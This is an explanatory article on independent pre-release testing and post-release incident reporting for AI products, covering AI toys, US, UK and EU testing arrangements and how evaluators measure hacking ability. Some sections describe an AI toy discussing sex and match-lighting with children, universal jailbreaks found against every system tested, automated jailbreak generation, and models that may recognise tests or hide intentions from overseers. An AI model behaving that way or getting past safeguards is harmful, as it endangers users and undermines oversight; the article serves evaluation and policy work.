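# Independent testing of AI products before release and incident reporting after it

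## What is tested, what is reported, and who does it

Independent testing and incident reporting are the two main ways in which people outside an AI company learn whether its products are safe. Testers examine a product before the company sells it or releases it to the public. Once the product is in use, companies, users and professionals such as doctors report what goes wrong, and public authorities use those reports to decide whether to demand a repair or take the product off the market. An AI product is an AI model, or a device or service that runs on one, that a company supplies to users. Examples include chatbots, software that reads medical scans, self-driving cars and talking teddy bears.

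For decades, governments have combined testing before release with incident reporting afterward for medicines, cars and aircraft. The arrangements for AI are newer and much less consistent. Some AI products fall under older product laws that already require both. Government testers get access to others, including the most powerful general-purpose models in the United States, largely through agreements that the law calls voluntary.

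### A model inside a toy

A model is the trained network, the software that takes in words, sounds or images and produces an output. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that the state's governor requested, describes foundation models as general-purpose technologies that take a great deal of data and computing power to make and can then be used in many applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at any given time. A system is a model plus whatever a company adds to it, such as standing instructions, content filters, a memory of earlier conversations, or software that turns speech into text. The product is what the customer gets, which may be the system alone (a chatbot on a website) or an object with the system inside.

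AI toys show why the difference matters. *AI Toys* (Common Sense Media, 2026) describes them as physical products with voice chatbots that connect to the internet. FoloToy's teddy bear, Kumma, ran on an OpenAI model. In late 2025 the US consumer group PIRG reported that its testers had been able to have sexual conversations with the bear. A day later, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, and FoloToy stopped selling Kumma for a time. So the quick sanction came from a private supplier enforcing its own terms of use. It is harder to say which public authority could have stepped in, because that depends on the layer.

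If any US agency is responsible for the model, it is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. But the task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and doesn't include bedtime conversation. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is responsible for the bear as a physical object, and can act if the battery burns a child or an eye comes loose. Its acting chairman told the toy industry in a speech that the agency "is not a content regulator" and has no authority over mental, emotional or psychological harm (Feldman, *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, 2026). That leaves the system between the model and the physical toy, which decides what the bear talks about. Two senators took this part to the Federal Trade Commission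 (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and asked it to investigate whether Mattel and other companies market such toys to parents deceptively (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026).

Others have acted without waiting for a federal answer. New York's governor signed a five-year ban on the sale of AI chatbot toys, Dent reported in November (*New York state bans AI chatbot toys for kids*, 2026). Amazon then removed most of them from its listings after pressure from child advocacy groups (LAist, *Amazon unlists most AI chatbot toys over child safety concerns*, 2026).

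European law divides the rules for AI toys differently. The European Union's new law on toy safety, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), requires makers to assess a toy before sale and, for digitally connected toys, to consider risks to mental health where appropriate. It deliberately sets no particular requirements for hazards that come from AI, and leaves those to the EU's AI Act. MediaLaws' *Talking Toys* concludes that the protections "remain dispersed across overlapping instruments". Makers follow the old toy safety directive until 1 August 2030, according to Eduverse's *Toy Safety Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2025/2509)*.

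How strictly the AI Act treats the bear depends partly on whether its chatbot counts as a "safety component". The EU amended that definition in July 2026, in a law reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The definition now excludes AI that serves only user assistance or convenience, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A toy maker could plausibly argue that chat is entertainment. An authority could answer that a bear that explains to a small child how to light matches, as Kumma once did, is a danger to health in the ordinary sense.

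### The vocabulary of tests and reports

Testing means running a product on chosen tasks and recording what it does. Pre-release testing happens before the company sells the product or opens it to the public. An auditor must be someone other than the developer, and may examine records and working practices as well as the product. The auditor checks these against criteria stated in advance, which a tester looking for problems does not need.

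Conformity assessment is a legal procedure in which the maker or an outside body shows, before sale, that a product meets legal requirements. Testing usually supplies some of the evidence, and the rest comes from design files, risk assessments, and a description of how the company controls quality. A product can pass a conformity assessment and still do badly on a test for something the law doesn't cover.

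Post-market monitoring is the systematic collection of evidence about how a product performs in use after it is sold, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An incident is an event in which the product contributes to harm. Companies must report incidents that the law classes as serious, but the threshold varies by jurisdiction, so the same event can be reportable in one and not in another. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as an automated car running a red light at an empty junction. Near misses are far more common than injuries in most industries, which makes them valuable as early warnings. Bommasani and colleagues use the medical term "adverse event reporting" for collecting reports of harm.

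A recall is a correction or removal of products that customers already have. For software, the correction is often an overnight update that the customer may never notice.

### Three designs of product safety law

Product safety laws differ mainly in who has to be satisfied before a product goes on sale. Some require approval from a public authority, which examines the maker's evidence and can refuse, as with new medicines. Others let the maker certify that its product meets the standards and start selling it, and the authority relies on inspections, incident reports and recalls to catch incorrect certifications. The United States regulates cars this way. A third group requires assessment by an outside specialist organisation before sale. In the EU this is typically a notified body, which a member state designates for the purpose and the maker usually pays.

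Real regimes mix the three. An American toy maker certifies its own product, but needs results from a laboratory that the CPSC accepts. A European toy maker can in some cases skip the outside body if it has followed harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Each design also relies on a different part of the system. Certification by the maker depends on effective recalls, and NYPIRG's *Toyland Report 2025* (2025) points out that virtually all American toy recalls are voluntary, because the CPSC does not automatically have the authority to order one.

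### The institutions

CAISSI has had three names in about three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The present name fits the wording of an executive order described in Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Since September 2026, the order has required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new term covers the same technology.

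CAISI's work has changed less than its name. The tasks in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced CAISI, match the centre's current list almost line for line. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates capabilities that may threaten national security. Unusually for a tester, it is also industry's main point of contact in the government and has instructions to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

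The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the closest British equivalent. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025) describes independently testing leading models before and after deployment and giving developers the findings so they can strengthen their safeguards.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it has a statute to enforce. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says developers' duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the 2026 amendments gave the Office new enforcement powers. Market surveillance authorities supervise most other products, including toys. These national bodies check goods already on sale and can order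 a correction or withdrawal.

Three American agencies cover particular kinds of product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medicines and many medical devices, including those that use AI, may go on sale, and collects reports of harm afterwards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, publishes the results of its crash tests, and can order recalls. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers household goods and toys. Feldman counted a record 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025, and reminded toy makers that the law requires them to pass on reports of harm.

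### Four questions about independence

Almost every testing body calls itself independent. How independent it is depends partly on who pays for the test, who chooses the tester, who controls access to the product, and who decides what the public gets to read.

Makers that pay for their own assessments can usually choose the assessor too. If they have several to choose from, they have a reason to prefer a lenient one, and the assessors know it. In consumer product testing, for example, Feldman said that the CPSC was revoking the accreditation of Chinese laboratories that had issued falsified test reports. A tax-funded public institute avoids this pressure, though a small budget (CAISSI's is about $10 million a year) creates others.

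Public testers of frontier models are weakest on access. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in September that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The institute has no commercial ties to either developer, but by this account its independence did not secure it access.

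Unpublished findings can help the developer, but they don't inform anyone else. By November 2026 CAISSI had stopped publishing its research on the safety of AI systems, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and members of Congress had asked why. It still issues guidance, and NIST lists a CAISSI draft on evaluation practices that is open for comment until February 2027. Such guidance is useful to other testers but doesn't let buyers compare models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had also finalised a voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it.

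A tester can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. Consumer groups have far less money and technical depth than a government institute, but once a toy is on sale they can buy it, test it and publish what they find without the maker's approval.

### Why developers' own tests are not enough

There is a reasonable case for leaving much of the testing to developers, who know their models best, have the computing power, and can test at stages of development that no outsider sees. Bommasani and colleagues accept much of this. They want policy to build on industry expertise and add independent ways to verify companies' safety claims, an approach they call "trust but verify".

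Part of the difficulty is a conflict of interest. A developer that has spent heavily on a model and faces a launch date also decides which tests to run, what counts as a pass and which results to release. Even if it does all of this honestly, an outsider has no way to tell. Bommasani and colleagues find "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommend legal protection for outside evaluators and whistleblowers.

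The other difficulty is scope, because even a developer acting in good faith tests its model for the uses it has in mind. The senators who wrote to the FTC noted OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, yet companies put chatbots into toys for much younger children. The toy maker can test the finished toy but usually cannot inspect the model. The EU's 2026 amendments try to close this gap for high-risk systems. When another company turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one, so a line in the terms of use may be enough to avoid it.

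Even a perfect pre-release test covers only the version tested. Unlike a kettle, an AI toy can change after purchase, because its maker can rewrite its instructions or filters remotely and the model supplier can replace the model. Kumma changed in this way. When it came back on sale, PIRG tested it again and found that it no longer taught children to light matches. An update can just as easily make a product worse, and it reaches every unit at once.

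Products that change after sale therefore need both testing and incident reporting. Tests can find faults before anyone uses the product, while reports can reveal problems caused by later changes or by uses the testers didn't anticipate. Reports can also miss harms. Feldman said that the CPSC's data showed no real-world injuries to children from AI in toys, but the agency collects data on physical injury, so a child whom a toy had frightened or misled would not be counted. If a product changes every few weeks, a report is also hard to use unless it records which version was running at the time, which the company usually knows but the parent filing the complaint rarely does.

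## How public testers get access to a model before release

An unreleased model exists only on computers that its developer controls, so a government institute can't test it until the developer grants access. The two sides have to agree on what the institute receives, how long it has access, what security measures apply, and who sees the results. CAISI and UK AISI get access mainly through agreements with developers, while the EU AI Office can demand it by law.

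### The American testing agreements

CAISI's access began in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute and signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. The briefing adds that the agreements made no provision for telling the public about the tests and did not include other frontier developers. A memorandum of understanding usually records intentions without creating enforceable duties, so the institute probably could not sue a company that held back a model.

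On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also announced that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that a spokesperson had confirmed the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. NIST didn't say which terms had changed. It said that, besides safety, the agreements are meant to give the government a clear picture of "the state of international AI competition".

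Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, because a public chatbot will normally refuse to write malware. From a refusal, a tester learns that the safeguard held against one particular wording, but very little about whether the model could have written the malware. Other people may find a wording that works, or steal the model and train the refusals out of it. Testing a version with reduced or no safeguards shows what the model could then do for them. It doesn't show how hard the safeguards are to get past, so a tester who wants to know both also needs the release version.

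The agreements allow testing in classified environments, where officials can use questions based on secret information about weapons or hacking. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and a taskforce of experts from several agencies gives regular feedback. By May CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST didn't give a standard length for a test or say that a developer must wait for the result.

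What CAISSI may do with a result is also fairly open. NIST mentions sharing information and "driving voluntary product improvements", so the developer gets the findings and decides whether to act on them. Developers publish some of the work. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, for instance, has sections on hacking tests by CAISSI and UK AISI. The findings may now be shared more widely within the government. The Associated Press reported in November that officials had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

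### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, a month after the May agreements, President Trump ordered a second route to access and gave most of the responsibility for it to security agencies. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set it up. The agencies they had to consult include NIST, CAISI's parent body, but the order doesn't name CAISI itself.

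The first step is a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at advanced hacking. Officials choose a threshold, and the NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has crossed it and counts as a "covered frontier model". Because the benchmark is classified, a developer may not know in advance exactly what its model has to do to qualify, though the order tells agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

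The second step is a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered model. If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early.

The 30 days are counted back from the developer's planned release to the trusted partners, not from the public release. The order sets no limit on the time between the two releases. It also doesn't require the government to reach a conclusion by day 30, and it doesn't specify what happens if the tests go badly. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Industry representatives objected that the longer window would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

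Anyone in government who handles a covered model must follow conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These conditions protect the developer but also make publication unlikely. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive model details would be an attractive target for attackers.

The order then states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The law and policy site Just Security argues that the president couldn't lawfully have imposed such a requirement through this order anyway, because it invokes no statute and a licensing scheme would need one. The disclaimer covers only that section, and another part of the order preserves the authority agencies already have under other laws. That authority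 includes export controls, which the Commerce Department used ten days later to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

The White House finalised the framework in August without publishing it, the test metrics or the date when companies would start using it, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Officials said that the tests are voluntary cybersecurity assessments and that talks on next steps had begun, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

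One large known exclusion is open models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves them out, including the leading Chinese ones. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the consultancy Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for open models, since it depends on developers' cooperation. That seems right, but it means the review can delay an American model while a comparable open model stays available to everyone.

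The Congressional Research Service warned in July that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if big developers stayed out, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. Outsiders can't check whether the final framework deals with any of these problems. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

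### GPT-5.6 and the question of permission

OpenAI had a new model ready before the framework existed. On 25 June 2026, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber and science offices had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The day before, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" it, in Axios' words.

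OpenAI complied with the request but objected publicly. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on 26 June, for partners whose participation the company had "shared with the government". That phrase is weaker than "government-approved" and leaves unclear whether officials could have rejected a partner. The company said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps good tools from the people who need them, including computer network defenders.

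CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told reporters that the administration had cleared the company to launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI announced that night that it would launch on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

A White House official rejected the whole description, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the companies and that any testing or meetings were voluntary. Axios's source for the June report said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, a model known for its hacking ability, and they wanted to know that the safeguards were adequate.

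Critics call the result a de facto licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier worked as an implicit threat to every other developer. It also warns that a president who can choose early users in secret could favour one political party or one company. (Its author, Adam Conner, wrote the October article on the framework's open questions.) The journalist Timothy B. Lee reached the same verdict during the preview in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). Dean Ball, who once advised the Trump administration on AI, had already described its earlier intervention over Mythos as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

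Some of the president's allies raised the opposite objection. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that the administration was departing from its own pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

The White House has the stronger legal argument, because no rule required OpenAI to wait and the order imposes no penalty for refusing. The claim that OpenAI gave in to a threat is plausible but hard to prove, and it is weakened by an Axios report that the company had been working with officials on the release since before the action against Anthropic. Still, OpenAI wanted a broad launch in June, put it off because the government asked, and went ahead after the government's testers had finished. A company can have reasons to do this other than fear of export controls. The law firm Skadden told clients that developers who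 stay out may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or early access to federal cybersecurity resources (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*).

A licensing law would normally give developers published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal, none of which they have under informal review. The Center for American Progress wants the government to keep the power to hold back a dangerous model, and concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it wants Congress to make that power temporary and explicit, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

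### Britain's voluntary access

UK AISI has no power to demand access to a model either. Since the government set it up in 2023, leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models before release. In return, they get skilled testers and early warning of weaknesses. The tests can go well beyond hacking and biology. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 lists UK AISI evaluations of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues what its developer intends) and its "monitorability" (how easily an overseer can spot bad behaviour from what the model writes as it works).

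The September 2026 reports that UK AISI would miss out on new models showed the weakness of this arrangement. Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior US official said the US government wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Politico reported the story first and a British official then confirmed it to Bloomberg.

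Anthropic hadn't given UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying that access was initially limited to US organisations and that it was working with the government to widen it. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this but said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The American request, whatever its exact timing, therefore didn't shut the institute out completely, though it showed that a third party could interrupt its access. Bloomberg describes UK AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but its funding didn't secure access to Mythos 5.1.

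The interruption may have been short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that developers could again share unreleased models with UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the companies had confirmed this at the time. Even if the report is right, another official request could stop the sharing again.

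This is the best argument for a statutory duty, which British politicians have been discussing for years. The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November, the then technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would make the developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Nearly two years later, testing was still voluntary. Butcher (2026), again relaying the Telegraph, wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the government was preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation.

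A legal duty to give access would hold every developer to the same terms and penalise those that refused. But a company that now gives the institute unusual access out of goodwill might then give only the legal minimum. Enforcement would also be awkward because the biggest developers are American. Britain can penalise a company for what it does in Britain, but the company could respond by launching there later or not at all.

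If Parliament had required testing before any model went on sale in Britain, the duty wouldn't yet have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations. A broader law could cover any developer with a British office, wherever it releases a model. Under that law, Anthropic would have been required to share the model while the American government was asking it not to. The statute might have prevailed over the request in court, but the American government had been willing to use export controls in June and could have turned its request into an order. A British duty would therefore work best alongside an understanding with Washington about who tests what, and when.

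### The EU AI Office's power to demand access

The European Union depends less on developers' goodwill. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses to cooperate. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began to apply.

The Office normally starts with documents. It can require the technical documentation that the Act obliges developers to keep, along with anything else it needs to judge whether they have complied. If the documents aren't enough, it can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations.

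To carry out the evaluation, the Commission can request access through a programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Its request must give the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons and a deadline. A developer that doesn't provide access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials and experts have to keep trade secrets confidential. If they find a serious problem, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market, while UK AISI can only recommend these steps.

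The EU's position is weaker on timing. The Act doesn't require a developer to submit its model and wait for a result before release, and the Office needs grounds before it can evaluate anything. Developers do have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, a set amount of training computation, so the Office may know about a powerful model while it is still in training. But the Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market, and a developer could contest a demand for access to one it hadn't yet offered there. The voluntary American and British arrangements can give testers access earlier.

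The phrase "further appropriate technical means" also leaves room for dispute, because the article doesn't mention a model's weights, the billions of numbers that the model learns in training. The weights are separate from the source code, which is the program that trains or runs the model. The Office could reasonably argue that the phrase covers the weights, but a developer worried about theft would probably offer a supervised connection to its own computers instead of handing them over.

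### What each level of access can answer

A tester's access can range from a login to a copy of the model and the company's files. Each higher level of access lets testers answer questions they couldn't answer with less.

| What the tester gets | Questions it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the release version | What can an ordinary or a determined user get out of the product? | Does a refusal mean that the model can't do the task, or only that it won't? |
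| Queries to a version with reduced safeguards | What could the model do for someone who got past the safeguards? | How hard are the safeguards to get past? |
| The model's full written reasoning, and the ability to train it further | Does the reasoning reveal intentions that the answer conceals? How cheaply can extra training restore a blocked ability? | What is happening inside the network? |
| The weights | Do internal signals suggest that the model recognises a test? Can a computed attack defeat the safeguards? | How did the developer train the model, and what did it already know? |
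| Internal records and staff | Did the training data contain the test questions? Which results did the developer leave out? Did it release the version that it submitted? | Anything that the company never recorded |

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help an amateur break into a hospital's network. The tester can query the release version to learn how often it refuses and how much effort it takes to overcome its refusals. With the stripped version, the tester can set the whole task and see how far the model gets. If the model fails, it might still succeed after extra training on hacking examples, which a criminal with a stolen copy could carry out. To check that, the tester has to be able to train the model, either with the weights or through a service the developer provides.

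Higher levels of access cost more money and carry a greater security risk. Every copy of the weights outside the company is another copy that someone could steal, so developers have good reason to keep the model on their own machines and let the tester connect to it. But the developer may then be able to see the test questions. That is unacceptable if the questions contain secret information about weapons, and a problem even if they don't, because a company that has seen the test can train its next model to pass it. Testing in classified facilities, which CAISI's agreements allow, is one way to avoid this. NIST didn't say whether the centre receives weights there.

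Of the upper levels of access, internal records take the least effort to provide but are perhaps the hardest to obtain. They can show that a developer ran the same test five times and published the best score, which a tester can't discover by querying the model. The American agreements and the executive order mostly cover access to models, whereas the EU can also demand documents. Some people want to go further and place evaluators inside the companies.

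In the United States, private auditors may see companies' records before government testers do. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a nonbinding accord with the White House, and on 3 December they agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor. An auditor with a contract can ask for files that a government tester with only a login won't see. But unless the accord sets minimum access for auditors, the company hiring the auditor can decide which files to share.

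## How a pre-release test is run and what it can prove

Most questions testers could ask a model would reveal nothing about danger. A useful test starts from a particular harm and works back to the tasks a model would have to complete to help someone cause it. UK AISI has described its methods publicly, and its work on hacking shows every step. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes the science as too young for a good result to certify that a model is safe.

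### From a harm to a set of tasks

The institute first maps how a model's abilities could lead to real damage, a step it calls risk modelling. To take over a company's computer network, for example, a criminal has to learn how the network is laid out, break into one machine, steal passwords, move to other machines and finally take control of all of them. Each stage takes skill that most criminals lack. The tester wants to know which stages a model could carry out or teach.

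Most of the institute's hacking tasks are "capture the flag" exercises. Staff hide a short string of text, the flag, in a simulated computer system and tell the model to find it by hacking. Each exercise tests a narrow skill, such as working out what a compiled program does. Models can be good at one kind of hacking and poor at another, so the set has to cover all the kinds that matter. UK AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network, to test whether a model can combine these skills. Taking over the network requires 32 steps.

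Some harms are too dangerous to test directly. No responsible tester would have a model guide someone through making a real pathogen, for example, so the institute uses harmless substitutes and works with specialists to check that they are suitable.

The tester should also define in advance what the test measures, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are the EU and nine countries, including Britain and the United States. For example, "good at hacking" would be too loose a definition, but "able to take over an undefended office network without human help" is narrow enough to test and makes clear that the result covers only undefended networks. In the longer term, UK AISI aims to decide before a test which scores would count as dangerous, so that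 nobody can change the threshold after seeing the results.

### Tools, instructions and repeated attempts

A language model on its own only produces text. To hack anything, it needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. Testers also refine the model's instructions, adjust its settings and, where their access allows, train it further or switch off its safeguards. They call this elicitation, and it can change the result a good deal. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes an experiment in which staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model. The model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

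Elicitation can also exaggerate what a model can do. A tester who keeps rewriting the instructions until the model passes a particular set of questions may have found instructions that work only for those questions. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Under its guidance, testers divide the questions into three groups. They explore with a handful, refine their methods on perhaps 70–80%, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run.

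The same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so UK AISI normally runs each task ten times. It also writes, reviews and approves its experiments and a draft of the report before it gets access to the model. This saves time and makes it harder to choose a flattering or alarming analysis afterwards.

### Human baselines and scoring

A model's score of 60% means little without knowing how people do on the same questions. UK AISI gave specialists, mostly with doctorates, two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. They scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best model was scoring up to 60% higher than the biologists, or about 61% of the marks, so it had passed them but was still getting a lot wrong.

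The human baseline depends on who takes part and under what conditions. Experts who have no internet access, little time and no reason to try hard will score badly, which makes the model look better. The right baseline also depends on the harm being tested for. If the worry is that a chatbot could help a novice cause harm, the test should compare novices with and without the chatbot.

The institute grades hacking tasks by the experience a person would need, from a technically minded non-expert to a specialist with at least ten years in the field. It also estimates how long a skilled person would take, which for The Last Ones is about 20 hours. Such an estimate is less reliable than a baseline from timing real people.

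Scoring a capture-the-flag task is easy, because the model either reports the flag or doesn't. Written answers need a marking scheme. For example, the institute marks a model's laboratory instructions out of ten, and a score below five means that an essential component is missing. Automated graders do much of this marking, and their scores are checked against human experts' scores. The institute has also had some of the instructions carried out in a laboratory to confirm that they work.

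Partial credit shows how close a model is to a dangerous ability it doesn't yet have. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6. Without partial credit, Opus 4.6 would have scored the same as a model that never got past the first machine.

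AI models have quickly improved at hacking tests. In early 2024 the best models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks, and no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and it then reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both substantially exceeded that trend.

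Evaluations therefore go out of date fast. The British and American institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December, according to UK AISI's list of publications. These are now useful mainly as evidence that two governments could test an unreleased model together. We can infer very little about a model released today from what those models couldn't do. The two institutes still cooperate. In July 2026 they jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and found it worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

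### Testing the safeguards separately

The tests above measure what a model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or off. UK AISI has experts attack the safeguards to find out whether a member of the public could get the model to do those things. The experts look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets the model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. By the time of the Trends Report, they had found one for every system they tested.

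A pass-or-fail score can't distinguish between systems if every system fails, so the institute measures how much effort it takes to break each one. It compared two systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a technique that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours and a newly invented attack. This is progress, but only at some companies and for some kinds of request. Across a range of models, the institute found almost no correlation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack.

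Hours of expert effort are an imperfect measure too. Once someone has found a jailbreak, they can share it with people who have no expertise. In February 2026 the institute described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A jailbroken model may also give wrong answers, or answers that a novice can't use. A jailbreak that takes ten minutes to find is therefore much more alarming on a model that is good at designing weapons than on one that isn't.

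### How much ten attempts can show

Mythos Preview took over the simulated network in three of ten attempts, which proves that it could do so but gives a poor estimate of how often it would succeed. The 95% confidence interval, the range of success rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 7% to 65%.

A month later the institute tested a newer version of the same model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, twice the earlier version's rate. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. Together the results suggest an improvement, though the first comparison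 wouldn't establish one by itself.

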